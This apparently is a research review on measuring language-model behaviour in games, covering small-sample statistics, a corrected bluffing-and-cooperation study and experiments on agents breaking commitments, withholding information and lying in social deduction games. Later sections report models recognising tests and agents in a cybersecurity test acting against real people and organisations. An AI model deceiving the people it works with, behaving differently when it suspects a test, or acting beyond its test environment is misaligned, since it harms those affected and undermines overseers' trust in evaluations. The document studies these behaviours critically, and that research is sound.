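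Singla and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing one model from each of seven developers. Contreras repeated the analysis leaving out one developer at a time, and no correlation of 0.20 or more between self-reports and people's ratings changed sign. The definition of verbosity, the one partial exception to the mismatch, depended more on which developers were included. Without OpenAI's four models, the group of questionnaire items that defined the trait had a similarity of only 0.61 to the original, where 0.95 means equivalent.

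A single unusual model can have an even larger effect. Suppose six models show no correlation between two measures, and a seventh is five standard deviations above their average on both. Pearson's coefficient for the seven is then about 0.8, which is significant. Spearman's coefficient, which uses ranks, would be just under 0.4, but it can still depend heavily on one model. Calculated from the ranks printed by Singla and colleagues, it is 0.50 for all seven models, 0.83 without Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.20 without Kimi K2. Anyone reporting a correlation across a small panel should recalculate it leaving out each model in turn, which takes minutes.

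If a conclusion depends on one model, the researcher should test more models like that one instead of removing it. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips and Kimi K2 lost the most, so they are among the most informative models in the panel.

### General capability as a common cause

Stronger models might do better on almost any test, including tests of social behaviour. They more often follow the required format, remember their opponents' moves and understand the rules. If capability correlates at 0.7 with the amount a model sends in a trust game and at 0.7 with how well it chooses its bluffs, the two measures will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 even if nothing else connects them.

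Capability is a plausible explanation for a correlation between two measures of poker play, but a weaker one for a correlation between poker and trust. It clearly matters in poker, where newer models play far better than GPT-4 did. Its relation to cooperation is less consistent, since Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its small ones, but GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less than the older GPT-4o Mini.

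If researchers have a separate capability score $c$, they can estimate what would remain of the correlation between $x$ and $y$ among equally capable models:

$$r_{xy \cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xc}^2)(1 - r_{yc}^2)}}$$

In the example above, adjusting for capability reduces the correlation to zero. But the adjustment uses up one degree of freedom, which with seven models raises the smallest significant correlation from 0.75 to 0.81. An imperfect capability score would also remove only part of the common cause's effect.

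Whether to adjust for capability depends on the purpose. If a company only wants to predict how models will behave in one game from how they behave in another, it doesn't matter that capability produces the correlation. But it matters a great deal to someone who claims that both games measure a disposition to treat other players well.

### Many scales and many games

A study with several questionnaires and several games can produce dozens of correlations. Suppose a researcher gave the seven poker models a questionnaire on five personality traits and compared each trait with each of the nine poker scores. If none of the traits were related to poker, about two of the 45 correlations would still be significant by chance.

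Contreras faced a smaller version of this problem when comparing five traits derived from chatbot behaviour with the Big Five. The strongest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, which would have a p-value of about 0.006 on its own with 25 models. Contreras used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of 25 p-values to be below 0.002 (0.05/25), so none of the correlations was significant. With seven models, a correlation would have to be about 0.93 to meet that threshold.

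Researchers can also run many tests without noticing. They may try several equity thresholds for a bluff, leave out a model that often failed to follow the format, or switch between total and median winnings. In the ranks printed by Singla and colleagues, the last choice changes the correlation from 0.50 to 0.63. Each choice may be reasonable, but choosing among the options after seeing the results makes the p-value too low. A p-value also doesn't account for mistakes in the analysis, and one team later retracted a correlation of −0.95 across seven models in a study of bluffing and cooperation.

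Comparing two correlations requires even more data than testing one. Suppose one panel of seven models gives a significant correlation of 0.80 and a different panel of seven gives a non-significant 0.40. The difference between the two correlations is not significant (p is about 0.34), so these results do not establish that the first relationship is stronger. Discriminant validity depends on such comparisons.

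### Models, personas and runs

A paper can report a correlation between trust and generosity based on thousands of data points that all come from one model. Such a correlation shows how trust and generosity vary together within that model, but it can't show whether more trusting models are also more generous.

| Correlation across | What differs between the data points | What a high correlation is evidence of |
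|---|---|---|
| Models | Training, size and developer | The two measures rank models in a similar order |
| Personas of one model | Descriptions in the prompt | The model associates a described trait with certain behaviour |
| Repeated runs of one model | Random word choice or technical settings | Changes in the model's answers go with changes in its actions |

Yeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 across personas between honesty-humility and money given away. Some of the variation came from reordering the sentences in each persona description. Adding more orders would narrow the interval around 0.74, but the correlation would still describe only one model's response to one set of descriptions.

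*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* also used a variety of characters, including a 25-year-old Catholic man from Arkansas with a low income. It compared models' predictions with how real people had behaved in trust games at stakes of $10, $44 and $100, and Llama 3.1 70B's predictions correlated highly with people's behaviour at all three. The correlations are evidence that Llama 3.1 70B has learned how groups of people differ, but they don't show how trusting it is compared with other models.

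A correlation within each model can even reverse across models. Suppose model A plays personas with trust levels of 1, 2 and 3 and sends $7, $8 and $9, while model B plays personas with trust levels of 3, 4 and 5 and sends $2, $3 and $4. The correlation within each model is +1. But model B has the higher average trust level and sends less, and pooling all six results gives a correlation of −0.54. A researcher who had tested only model A's personas would have wrongly predicted that the model with the higher average trust level sends more.

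### Better designs

No published study appears to have given the same models a trust game, a test of bluffing at poker and a questionnaire, so there are no correlation coefficients for the three measures. Affonso tested 25 models on trust games, but not on poker or questionnaires. Existing results can't be combined to estimate how trust relates to bluffing, because only three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, appear both in that study and in the poker tournaments of Singla and colleagues. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so even if they ranked the same on trust and bluffing, the two-sided p-value would be one in three.

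A new study would need at least 30 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for 0.3. It would need more if many of them came from the same developers. Reaching those numbers would probably mean including older and smaller models. A panel that ranges from weak models to the best available has more variation, but much of it will be in capability. To account for this, the study could recruit several models at each level of capability and check whether the correlation also appears within each level.

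Multilevel models, statistical models that separate different sources of variation, let researchers use every run without pretending that runs are independent. A simple version for the trust game is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + d_{k(i)} + m_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the amount model $i$ sends in run $j$, and $x_i$ is the model's bluff rate. The term $d_{k(i)}$ is the effect shared by models from the same developer, $m_i$ is the effect specific to model $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is random variation in a single run. The uncertainty in $\beta_1$, which measures the link between bluffing and trust, then depends mainly on the number of models and developers. A researcher who also varies personas can add the difference between each persona's bluff rate and its model's average as a separate predictor. This separates the correlation across models from the correlation across personas within a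 model.

Whether a result is significant can depend on the method of analysis. Contreras found that self-reported verbosity significantly predicted people's 906 individual ratings when the analysis allowed for ratings of the same model to be related (p = 0.011), but not when it also allowed for differences between raters and prompts.

Researchers should measure reliability. They can divide each model's hands or rounds into two random halves, correlate the scores from the two halves across models, and adjust for each half having less data. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether the ranking lasts. Singla and colleagues collected their data over 27 days and note that model versions changed during that time, so some apparent random error could be real change in the models.

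A researcher may not need a panel of models to test whether a kind of training changes both trust and bluffing. The experiment by Kumar and colleagues could show that a kind of training changes trust because the copies of the model differed only in their training. A team could also measure bluffing in those copies. Differences between developers could not explain the result, but it would apply to only one model until others repeated the experiment with other models.

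Finally, researchers can register their predictions before collecting data and later list any departures from the plan, as Contreras did. For a study of trust and bluffing, the registration should specify the models, the main pair of measures, what counts as a bluff and as an opportunity to bluff, and the rule for excluding a model. Predicting the direction of a correlation in advance also justifies a one-sided test, which lowers the significance threshold for a correlation across seven models from 0.75 to 0.67. Because new models come out regularly, a team could run a stricter test by publishing its prediction now, applying it only to models released afterwards, and reporting the result once 30 of them have played.

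## A corrected study of bluffing and cooperation in seven models

In the corrected version of their 2026 study of language models, Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew two findings about how bluffing relates to other social skills, after auditing their data and discovering that their software had filled in many of the moves. The first version, *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, had reported that models with high ratings in a bluffing game had low ratings in a perspective-taking game (a correlation of −0.95) and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma (−0.82).

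### The games and the ratings

The seven models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each played every other model and a copy of itself, for a total of 1,855 games of five types.

The bluffing game, Strategic Claim, lasts ten rounds. In each round, both players privately receive a number from 1 to 6. Each player claims to have a number, which can't be lower than the real one, and sets a threshold from 1 to 7. The player challenges the opponent's claim if it reaches the threshold, so a threshold of 7 means never challenging. The first version gives these payoffs:

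| Claim | If the opponent doesn't challenge | If the opponent challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Claimant gets the number claimed | Challenger loses 2 |
| Bluff | Claimant gets the number claimed plus 2 | Claimant loses 4, challenger gains 3 |

A player with a 2 who claims 5 gets 7 points if the bluff works and loses 4 if it doesn't. An honest claim is worth 2 points, so bluffing scores more on average as long as the opponent challenges less than 5/11 of the time, or about 45%. The opponent gains on average by challenging if more than 40% of such claims are bluffs.

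The prisoner's dilemma used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, with 5 for a lone defector. Games lasted 7 to 15 rounds, and players could exchange messages before each decision, including promises to cooperate.

The perspective-taking game, Text-Dixit, uses descriptions of six surreal scenes. One player, the storyteller, knows which scene is the target and gives a short clue. The storyteller then predicts how confident the other player will be in their guess, and scores more for an accurate prediction. The remaining two games are a word-matching game and an auction.

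Pechon-Elkins and Chun turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Every model starts at 1,500. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is a surprise. Each type of game has its own ratings.

These ratings measure who outscored whom, not how often a model bluffs or cooperates. GPT-4o-mini bluffed rarely but had a higher bluffing rating than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which bluffed often. The cooperation rating is even more misleading, because a high one is a sign of successful exploitation. Two players who make the same choice in a round of the dilemma get the same score, so a player gets ahead only by defecting while the other cooperates.

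### Empty replies recorded as moves

The harness limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), including any hidden reasoning before the visible answer. Some models reason at length, and when one reached the limit while still reasoning, it returned an empty reply. The harness then recorded a fixed move for it, which was a non-bluff in Strategic Claim and "defect" in the dilemma.

Kimi K2 was the worst affected, with 99.5% of its replies empty in Strategic Claim and 78% in the dilemma. In Strategic Claim, 86% of GPT-5-mini's replies were also empty. In rounds where the model held a 1, 2 or 3, Kimi K2 was recorded as bluffing 0.3% of the time and GPT-5-mini 12.7%, so both looked unusually honest.

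GPT-5-mini may have bluffed often. If only 14% of its replies were real and bluffs made up 12.7% of all its recorded moves with low numbers, then about 90% of its real replies with low numbers were bluffs. This assumes that empty replies were equally common with high and low numbers. The real replies are also a biased sample, because they come from rounds in which the model reasoned briefly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun draw no conclusions about either model's bluffing.

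In the dilemma, the fixed moves looked like a strategy that developed over time. Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% during the game, which the first version attributed to well-timed defection. The decline more likely happened because the prompt grew longer as the game went on, so the model reasoned for longer and ran out of tokens more often.

The first version also credited Kimi K2 with unusual strategic rationality. It used a standard model of imperfect play, quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better-paying actions more often but not always. The probability of choosing action $a$, which has an expected payoff of $U(a)$, is

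$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\lambda U(b)}}$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the player chooses at random, and at higher values payoffs have more influence on the choice. The estimate for Kimi K2 in the dilemma was 1.10, while every other model's was close to zero. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn this result because the software produced most of the defections.

Even with valid data, $\lambda$ would be a poor measure of rationality in this game. The analysis treated each round separately, and within a single round defecting always gives a higher payoff. A model that usually cooperates therefore gets a $\lambda$ of zero, the same as one that chooses at random. GPT-4o-mini's estimate was about zero even though it cooperated 99.5% of the time, which is far from random and may be sensible when the game continues.

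The word-matching game had a similar fault. Players tried to name the same word, and the software recorded fragments of unusable replies as if they were choices. As a result, players appeared to agree on "word" in 62 games, making it the second most common match. Every model's rating in this game was exactly 1,500 because the software always gave both players the same score, however they played. The task was easy, and the first version wrongly concluded that this was why the ratings didn't separate the models.

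### How the fault produced correlations

The table shows the ratings in the first version.

| Model | Perspective-taking | Bluffing | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1681 | 1187 | 1886 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1634 | 1258 | 1566 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1581 | 1499 | 1415 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1463 | 1571 | 1323 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1406 | 1680 | 1436 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1386 | 1651 | 1320 |
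| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1333 | 1687 | 1442 |

Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini have the two lowest bluffing ratings and the two highest cooperation ratings. The fault explains both of Kimi K2's extreme ratings. A player who never bluffs misses the largest payoffs in Strategic Claim, and one who nearly always defects takes 5 points from every partner who keeps cooperating.

The fault also distorted the ratings of models that replied normally, a distortion Pechon-Elkins and Chun call the zombie-opponent effect. When a model loses Elo points, its opponents gain them. In bluffing, two models were rated near 1,200 and the other five averaged about 1,618, partly from beating opponents that played fixed moves. In the dilemma, Kimi K2 reached 1,886 by taking points from the other six, which averaged about 1,417.

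The correlation between bluffing and cooperation depended almost entirely on the two affected models. Removing them from the table changes it from −0.82 to about +0.2. In the corrected analysis, it is +0.04 across the five models with valid data. The 95% interval by Fisher's method is about −0.87 to +0.89, so there is no longer evidence of a link in either direction.

The correlation between perspective-taking and bluffing was harder to recognise as an error. In the first version, it stayed between −0.99 and −0.93 whichever of the seven models was left out. With both Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini left out, the ratings in the table still give −0.96. Leaving out models doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining models' ratings still include points won from fixed moves. The ratings have to be recalculated without the affected games.

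A first set of corrections moved this correlation from −0.95 to −0.81. Restricting the analysis to the four models with valid data moved it to −0.36, with an interval of −0.96 to +0.85. Fisher's method gives a wider 95% interval, from −0.98 to +0.92. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that their data can't show whether the two abilities trade off.

The first version supported the correlation of −0.95 with a permutation test (p = 0.001). But such a test can't show whether a pattern comes from the models or from the software that recorded their moves.

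The auction was meant to show that the other ratings reflected more than general strategic ability, because bidding well in it did not require modeling the opponent's mind. Its ratings correlated at only 0.09 to 0.14 with the other three sets. Even before the fault was found, this was weak evidence, because with only seven models the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.70 to +0.80.

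### The wrong benchmark

The first version also compared bluff rates with the wrong equilibrium, in which a player bluffs 29% of the time with a 1, 33% with a 2 and 40% with a 3, for an average of 34%. Models bluffed with 52% of their low numbers in the first two rounds and 35% in the last two, so they seemed to be learning to play almost perfectly.

The supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium, because a player can gain by deviating from it. Bluffers always claim 6 and opponents always challenge claims of 5 or more, so every bluff fails and loses 4 points. A player with a 1 would do much better to claim 4, which nobody would challenge, and collect 6 points. The first version calculates this gain in its appendix as about 6.4 points a round. It describes the strategy as an approximation but keeps 34% as the benchmark.

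Pechon-Elkins and Chun later computed the exact equilibrium, in which players bluff with two thirds of their low numbers. The recorded bluff rate therefore moved away from equilibrium during the game.

The empty replies made this mistake harder to notice. Across all seven models, the bluff rate with low numbers was about 39%, close to the false benchmark of 34%. Without Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, it was about 55%. Two unrelated errors, one in the theory and one in the data, had made the benchmark and the measured rate seem to agree.

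A researcher can catch the first error by calculating each player's best response to the proposed equilibrium and checking that nobody gains by switching strategies. This takes very little computation in a game with six numbers. The calculation would also be worth running on the rules as the software applies them. In this study, models sometimes claimed less than their real number, which the published rules did not allow, and the first analysis dropped those rounds.

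### What the valid replies show

The corrected bluff rates still differ widely between models. The table counts only rounds in which a model held a 1, 2 or 3.

| Model | Low-number rounds | Share with a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 649 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 629 | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 648 | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 395 | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 375 | 10.9% |

The gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini is too large to be due to chance. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash is less certain, because the token limit cut off many of its replies and the researchers had to extract its moves from what remained. Games against opponents whose moves came from the software may also have slightly distorted all five rates.

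Three of the models bluffed at close to the equilibrium rate of 67%, but they did not play the equilibrium strategy, which is to always bluff with some low numbers and never with others. The models' individual decisions matched that strategy only 29% to 56% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s, although a player with a 1 has the most to gain from bluffing.

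Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether game theory could predict decisions held back from the analysis. For each model, they compared several game-theoretic predictions with a simple rule that assumed the same chance of bluffing whatever the player's number. No game-theoretic prediction did clearly better than this rule. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, a constant rate of two thirds did equally well, but it also ignores the player's number. The models therefore differed in their tendency to bluff in this game, but there is no good evidence that strategic reasoning produced those differences.

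The first version also reported that cooperation in the dilemma fell from 88% in the first two rounds to 70% in rounds nine and ten. After correction, counting only valid replies, it stayed between 89% and 95%. The models were so similar that it would be hard to tell whether more cooperative models bluff less, even with perfectly clean data.

A follow-up suggests that a model's tendency to bluff may not carry over to its newer versions. Playing against copies of themselves, DeepSeek V3 bluffed with 52% of its low numbers and DeepSeek V3.2 with 29%. The follow-up's comparison of Kimi K2 with Kimi K2.5 is meaningless because K2.5, unlike K2, returned no empty replies. The apparent change in strategy could just be the difference between answering and not answering.

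### Rewording the bluffing game

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether models would bluff as often if the prompt described the same game differently. The original prompt described claims and challenges. A formal version used terms such as "report" and "verification threshold", and a minimal version gave little more than the payoffs. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played ten games against a copy of themselves under each prompt.

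In the first version of the study, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both stopped bluffing completely when the wording changed. The paper concluded that words like "claim" and "challenge" had switched on a game-playing mode. But in the corrected results, rewording raised GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate with low numbers from 8% to about 65%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59%.

The original bluffing rates of zero should have raised suspicion. Neither model bluffed once in any of the four reworded conditions, though each included about 100 decisions with low numbers. Either real behaviour or a default move could produce such uniform results, and reading a few of the raw replies would have been enough to tell which.

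Rewording the prompt changed GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate by almost as much as the widest gap between models in the main experiment. It looks much more honest than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the original prompt but bluffs slightly more than Haiku on the reworded ones. A ranking of models by bluff rate under one prompt could therefore be wrong under another, even with valid data from thousands of rounds.

The test can't show whether the vocabulary or the explanation of the game mattered, because the prompts changed both. The formal version changed the vocabulary and added an explanation of how the game worked. The minimal version removed the vocabulary and most of the explanation. GPT-4o-mini might have bluffed more because the new words sounded less like lying, or because it understood the payoffs better. A cleaner test would change only the vocabulary in one version and only the explanation in another.

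### Checking recorded moves

The simplest check would have been to count empty replies for each model. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its API marks a reply as incomplete when it reaches the token limit, and gives the reason, even if the model has produced no visible text. This study set the limit at 1,024 tokens, while the guide recommends allowing at least 25,000 to begin with, and Kimi's documentation recommends at least 16,000 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

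Other studies have had the same problem. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), which tested how models generate text from a collection of documents, 42 of 234 first attempts were empty. After the researchers raised the token limit to 4,096 and allowed one retry at 8,192, 1.8% to 5.4% of replies were still missing, depending on the condition. The paper recommends reporting empty replies separately instead of marking them wrong, and warns that results based only on complete replies show how well a model does when it answers, not how well it does overall.

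A game with few recorded errors may still contain substituted moves. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition in which 76 teams entered agents in four games, including a three-player prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma had no recorded errors in the final stage, which the organisers attribute partly to a default move that replaced invalid ones. In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, half of the final-stage games contained at least one error, and agents could rise in the rankings by surviving their opponents' mistakes. The competition's logs keep the original text of invalid moves, so researchers can separate them from real choices.

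Random replacement moves are less likely than fixed ones to look like a consistent personality. *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games, discloses that its harness plays one random action whenever a model returns none. But in a prisoner's dilemma, random moves would still make an unresponsive model appear to cooperate half the time, and its partner would be reacting to choices the model never made. It is better to retry with a higher limit and, if that fails, to abandon the game and record it as missing.

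Researchers can also test the whole system before using it by entering a dummy player that always returns an empty reply. If the dummy receives a bluff rate, a cooperation rate or a rating, the software is producing behaviour that no model chose. In this study, the dummy would have looked perfectly honest in Strategic Claim and completely selfish in the dilemma, much like Kimi K2's recorded profile.

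## Whether play in games predicts conduct outside them

A model's play in one game only moderately predicts its play in another. Researchers have barely tested whether play in games predicts conduct in ordinary tasks, such as negotiating a contract, although a company deploying the model would want to know this.

### From one game to another

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents break their word in six games. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would tell the others, announced an action to the group, and then chose an action. An agent broke its commitment if its action differed from its announcement, and the break was premeditated if the announcement also differed from the action it had planned.

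The table gives the share of rounds in which agents broke their commitments when all five ran the same model. The brackets give the share of those breaks that were premeditated. The figures come from Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), which covers the same experiment.

| Game | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: players split a restaurant bill | 98% (100%) | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) |
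| El Farol: a bar is fun only if under half the players go | 99% (100%) | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: one player must pay or everyone loses | 66% (87%) | 29% (5%) | 62% (44%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: overfishing empties a lake | 10% (28%) | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) |
| Public Goods: players can live off others' contributions | 88% (95%) | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 25% (75%) | 15% (76%) | 0% |

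In an analysis of variance on these 18 rates, the choice of model accounts for about 16% of the variation, the choice of game for about 35%, and the pairing of model and game for about half. The models' ranking varies less across games than their rates do. Llama broke the most commitments in five of the six games, and Claude broke the fewest in four of those five. But Llama broke the fewest in the fishing game, so a company that had tested only that game would have chosen Llama as the most honest of the three.

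A broken commitment isn't always a harmful lie. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. Llama agents must have announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, because they averaged 2.99 points a round, and each player gets 3.00 when everyone orders the cheap meal. The thesis says they did the reverse, which doesn't fit that payoff. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both stopped lying by the fourth round, but only because they now announced that they would order the expensive meal.

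Results from groups of identical agents also did not hold in mixed groups. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round in the same game. When the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap meal, the Llama agent ordered it, and the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one.

Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tried to forecast play directly. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in game-theoretic scenarios. After seeing a model's choices in five to ten scenarios, their method forecast its behaviour in others with an average $R^2$ of 0.51, and 0.70 at best. The usual definition is

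$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is what the model did, $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast and $\bar{y}$ is the average. At 0.51, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70%, of the error from guessing the average every time. That is a useful gain from so few scenarios, but all of them were games.

The same study gives a reason for caution about games between copies of one model. When a partner's choices were correlated with their own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. High cooperation between copies may therefore reflect an expectation that the partner will choose the same way, which wouldn't apply to a customer or supplier. An instruction to be "rational" also moved some models in opposite directions.

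Models' skill rankings change from game to game. In *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten models, most of them small, played 22 social games. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in a smuggling game that rewards bluffing. Across the four bluffing games, Gemma 3 4B came third and the much larger Gemma 3 27B came last.

### Taking strategy out of the prompt

The high rates of premeditation in the repeated games may be partly due to the procedure. The prompts told agents to maximise their outcome and to plan both an action and an announcement, then required them to make the announcement. Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed these features in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a study of "strategic silence" also presented at ICML in 2026.

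Four GPT-5.4 agents explored a small world for ten rounds while a shared settlement used up food and water. Each agent saw only what happened in its own region and could send messages or stay silent. The prompts contained no payoff table and didn't mention deception, honesty or strategy. The aligned agents' goal was to keep the settlement alive, and the competitive agents' goal was to end with the most resources. Mixed groups had two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one whose goal was to visit every region. Each kind of group played 50 times.

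A program compared every message with what the sender had personally seen and counted invented claims, omissions and vague understatements as deceptive. A judge model then compared each agent's private plan with its messages, and classified a plan to withhold information as premeditated deception even if the agent sent nothing. In the table, a turn is one agent's part in one round.

| Group | Deceptive share of checkable messages | Turns with premeditated deception | Turns with unplanned deception | Premeditated turns with no deceptive message |
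|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% | 4.75% | 20.10% | 61.1% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 10.15% | 12.20% | 85.2% |
| Competitive | 21.65% | 24.65% | 6.15% | 92.9% |

Competitive agents planned deception about five times as often as aligned agents, but they nearly always planned to deceive by staying silent. They sent half as many messages and spent more of their turns gathering resources for themselves. Multiplying the columns shows that agents in every group planned and sent a deceptive message in only 1.5% to 1.9% of turns. Competitive goals therefore increased planned silence but not planned lies, so anyone who doesn't count silence as deception would conclude that the goals had little effect on planned deception.

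The premeditated deceit found in the repeated games now seems less likely to be a trait of the models themselves. Among the simulation's turns with a deceptive message, the agent had planned the deception in 8% in aligned groups and 22% in competitive ones, compared with more than 90% in the repeated games where agents broke their word most. Shi suggests that the contrast may come from the required announcement, the explicit payoffs, or stage names such as "plan" and "announcement", which may prompt a model to think about the gap between them. The simulation changed all three at once and used a different model, so it can't show which mattered. An earlier experiment in the thesis also suggests that the procedure matters. Nine models played one-shot versions of the same six games with assigned announcements and no planning stage. They broke the announcements more than half the time, mostly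 without mentioning this in their reasoning.

The rate for aligned agents may be too high, because the program counted a true report as invented if the sender had heard it from another agent instead of seeing it. Aligned agents talked the most, so they had the most chances to pass on such reports. Some of their false claims may also have been guesses. In every group, invented claims became more common as supplies ran down, rising from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 31–41% in the last.

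The simulation also still had some features of a game, such as rounds and fixed moves. Agents read in the prompt that surviving players would be ranked by their gold, which gave even aligned agents a reason to compete.

### Lies told in words

A poker bluff lasts a few bets at most and involves no false statements. Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Werewolf, requires players to tell lies and keep them consistent. A hidden evil team, led by a player called the Demon, kills someone each night, and each day everyone votes on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games in which one model played the whole good team and another the whole evil team.

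In one match, GPT-6 Astra played the evil side and Claude Opus 5.5 played the good side. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who learns which players might be evil. An evil teammate privately offered to let the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them used a special power to confirm he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and evil won. Unlike a poker bet, this required coordination, a sacrifice, and a forecast of how the evidence would look to others.

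The matches measure a model's ability much better than its willingness to deceive. GPT-6 Astra was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that it would win about 92% of their games, but this doesn't show that it is more willing to deceive, because a player on the evil team can hardly play without deceiving. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf, notes that a player's role also doesn't show which of its statements are lies. For example, in another of Patel's matches, an evil player truthfully told the village who the Demon was, because she would secretly take his place when he died.

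In the card game Coup, each player has two hidden character cards and can claim any character's power, truthfully or not. Another player can challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card. Imran ran 53 games between six models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six sometimes bluffed. Bluffs succeeded less often when players could talk in public, although models didn't consistently bluff less.

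Imran considered poker but wanted a game "less sensitive to initial conditions", presumably meaning less dependent on the luck of the deal. Coup also makes bluffing easier to measure, because every claim is true or false and a bluff rate doesn't depend on a threshold for what counts as a weak hand. But the prompt told the models that they could bluff, and Imran notes that they had probably learned Coup strategy in training. Fifty-three games are also too few to compare bluff rates precisely.

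### Recognising a game or a test

A model may bluff in poker only because the setting is recognizably a game, even without an instruction to deceive. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four agents choose between three rooms with food and one "death room". An agent scored 2 points for being alone in a food room and fewer for sharing one, and it lost a point in the death room. One agent secretly had information identifying each room. It could get the top score either by keeping quiet or by warning the others and agreeing with them on who went where.

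Nobody told the informed agent to deceive, but it misled the others or withheld the information in 73% of runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, with 49 runs per model. The effects of small prompt changes varied widely. When all four agents knew that one of them had the information, the rate fell from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed the rate only for Claude Opus 5, where it fell to 76%.

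A rate measured in a game is a weak basis for predicting a model's conduct under a completely different prompt if one sentence can move that rate from 90% to zero. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the language and framing of a game sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model did.

Casey and colleagues acknowledge that models may give less weight to the consequences of deception in what they treat as a game. They also argue that models behave better when a situation looks like a test, so the measured deception rates are probably too low. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger, so the rates could overestimate or underestimate deception outside games.

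Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. An agent may also mistake a real situation for a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute noticed unusual data transfers in July 2026 and then found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. Constellation Research, a technology research firm, quotes the institute as uncertain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. A model may not believe that a target is real even when told so.

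### The case for games

Games are popular because they make behavior easy to measure, but that doesn't make play a good predictor of conduct outside them. The payoffs are explicit, so researchers know exactly when a lie benefits the player. They can repeat the same situation thousands of times and compare the results with an equilibrium or with decades of data from people. The rules also determine who won, so researchers don't need a judge model.

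Typical experiments also differ from real use in ways that could matter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most game studies give a model a script and no tools, while deployed agents often search files, send messages and run programs. Models can also play well for worrying reasons. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with 50 people in 24 games and found that some models cooperated while giving opportunistic reasons. People's actions, reasons and messages were more consistent with one another than the models' were, although Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, also judged the reasons.

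Some evidence links play in games with performance outside them. A study by He and colleagues measured how often models gave away a secret in two games, Chameleon and Spyfall. Models that kept secrets better also did better on PrivacyLens, a test of whether a model recognises when it shouldn't share private information. The correlations were 0.76 and 0.65. Ratings for winning games with hidden roles correlated with PrivacyLens at only 0.32, so a specific behaviour may be a better predictor than overall success.

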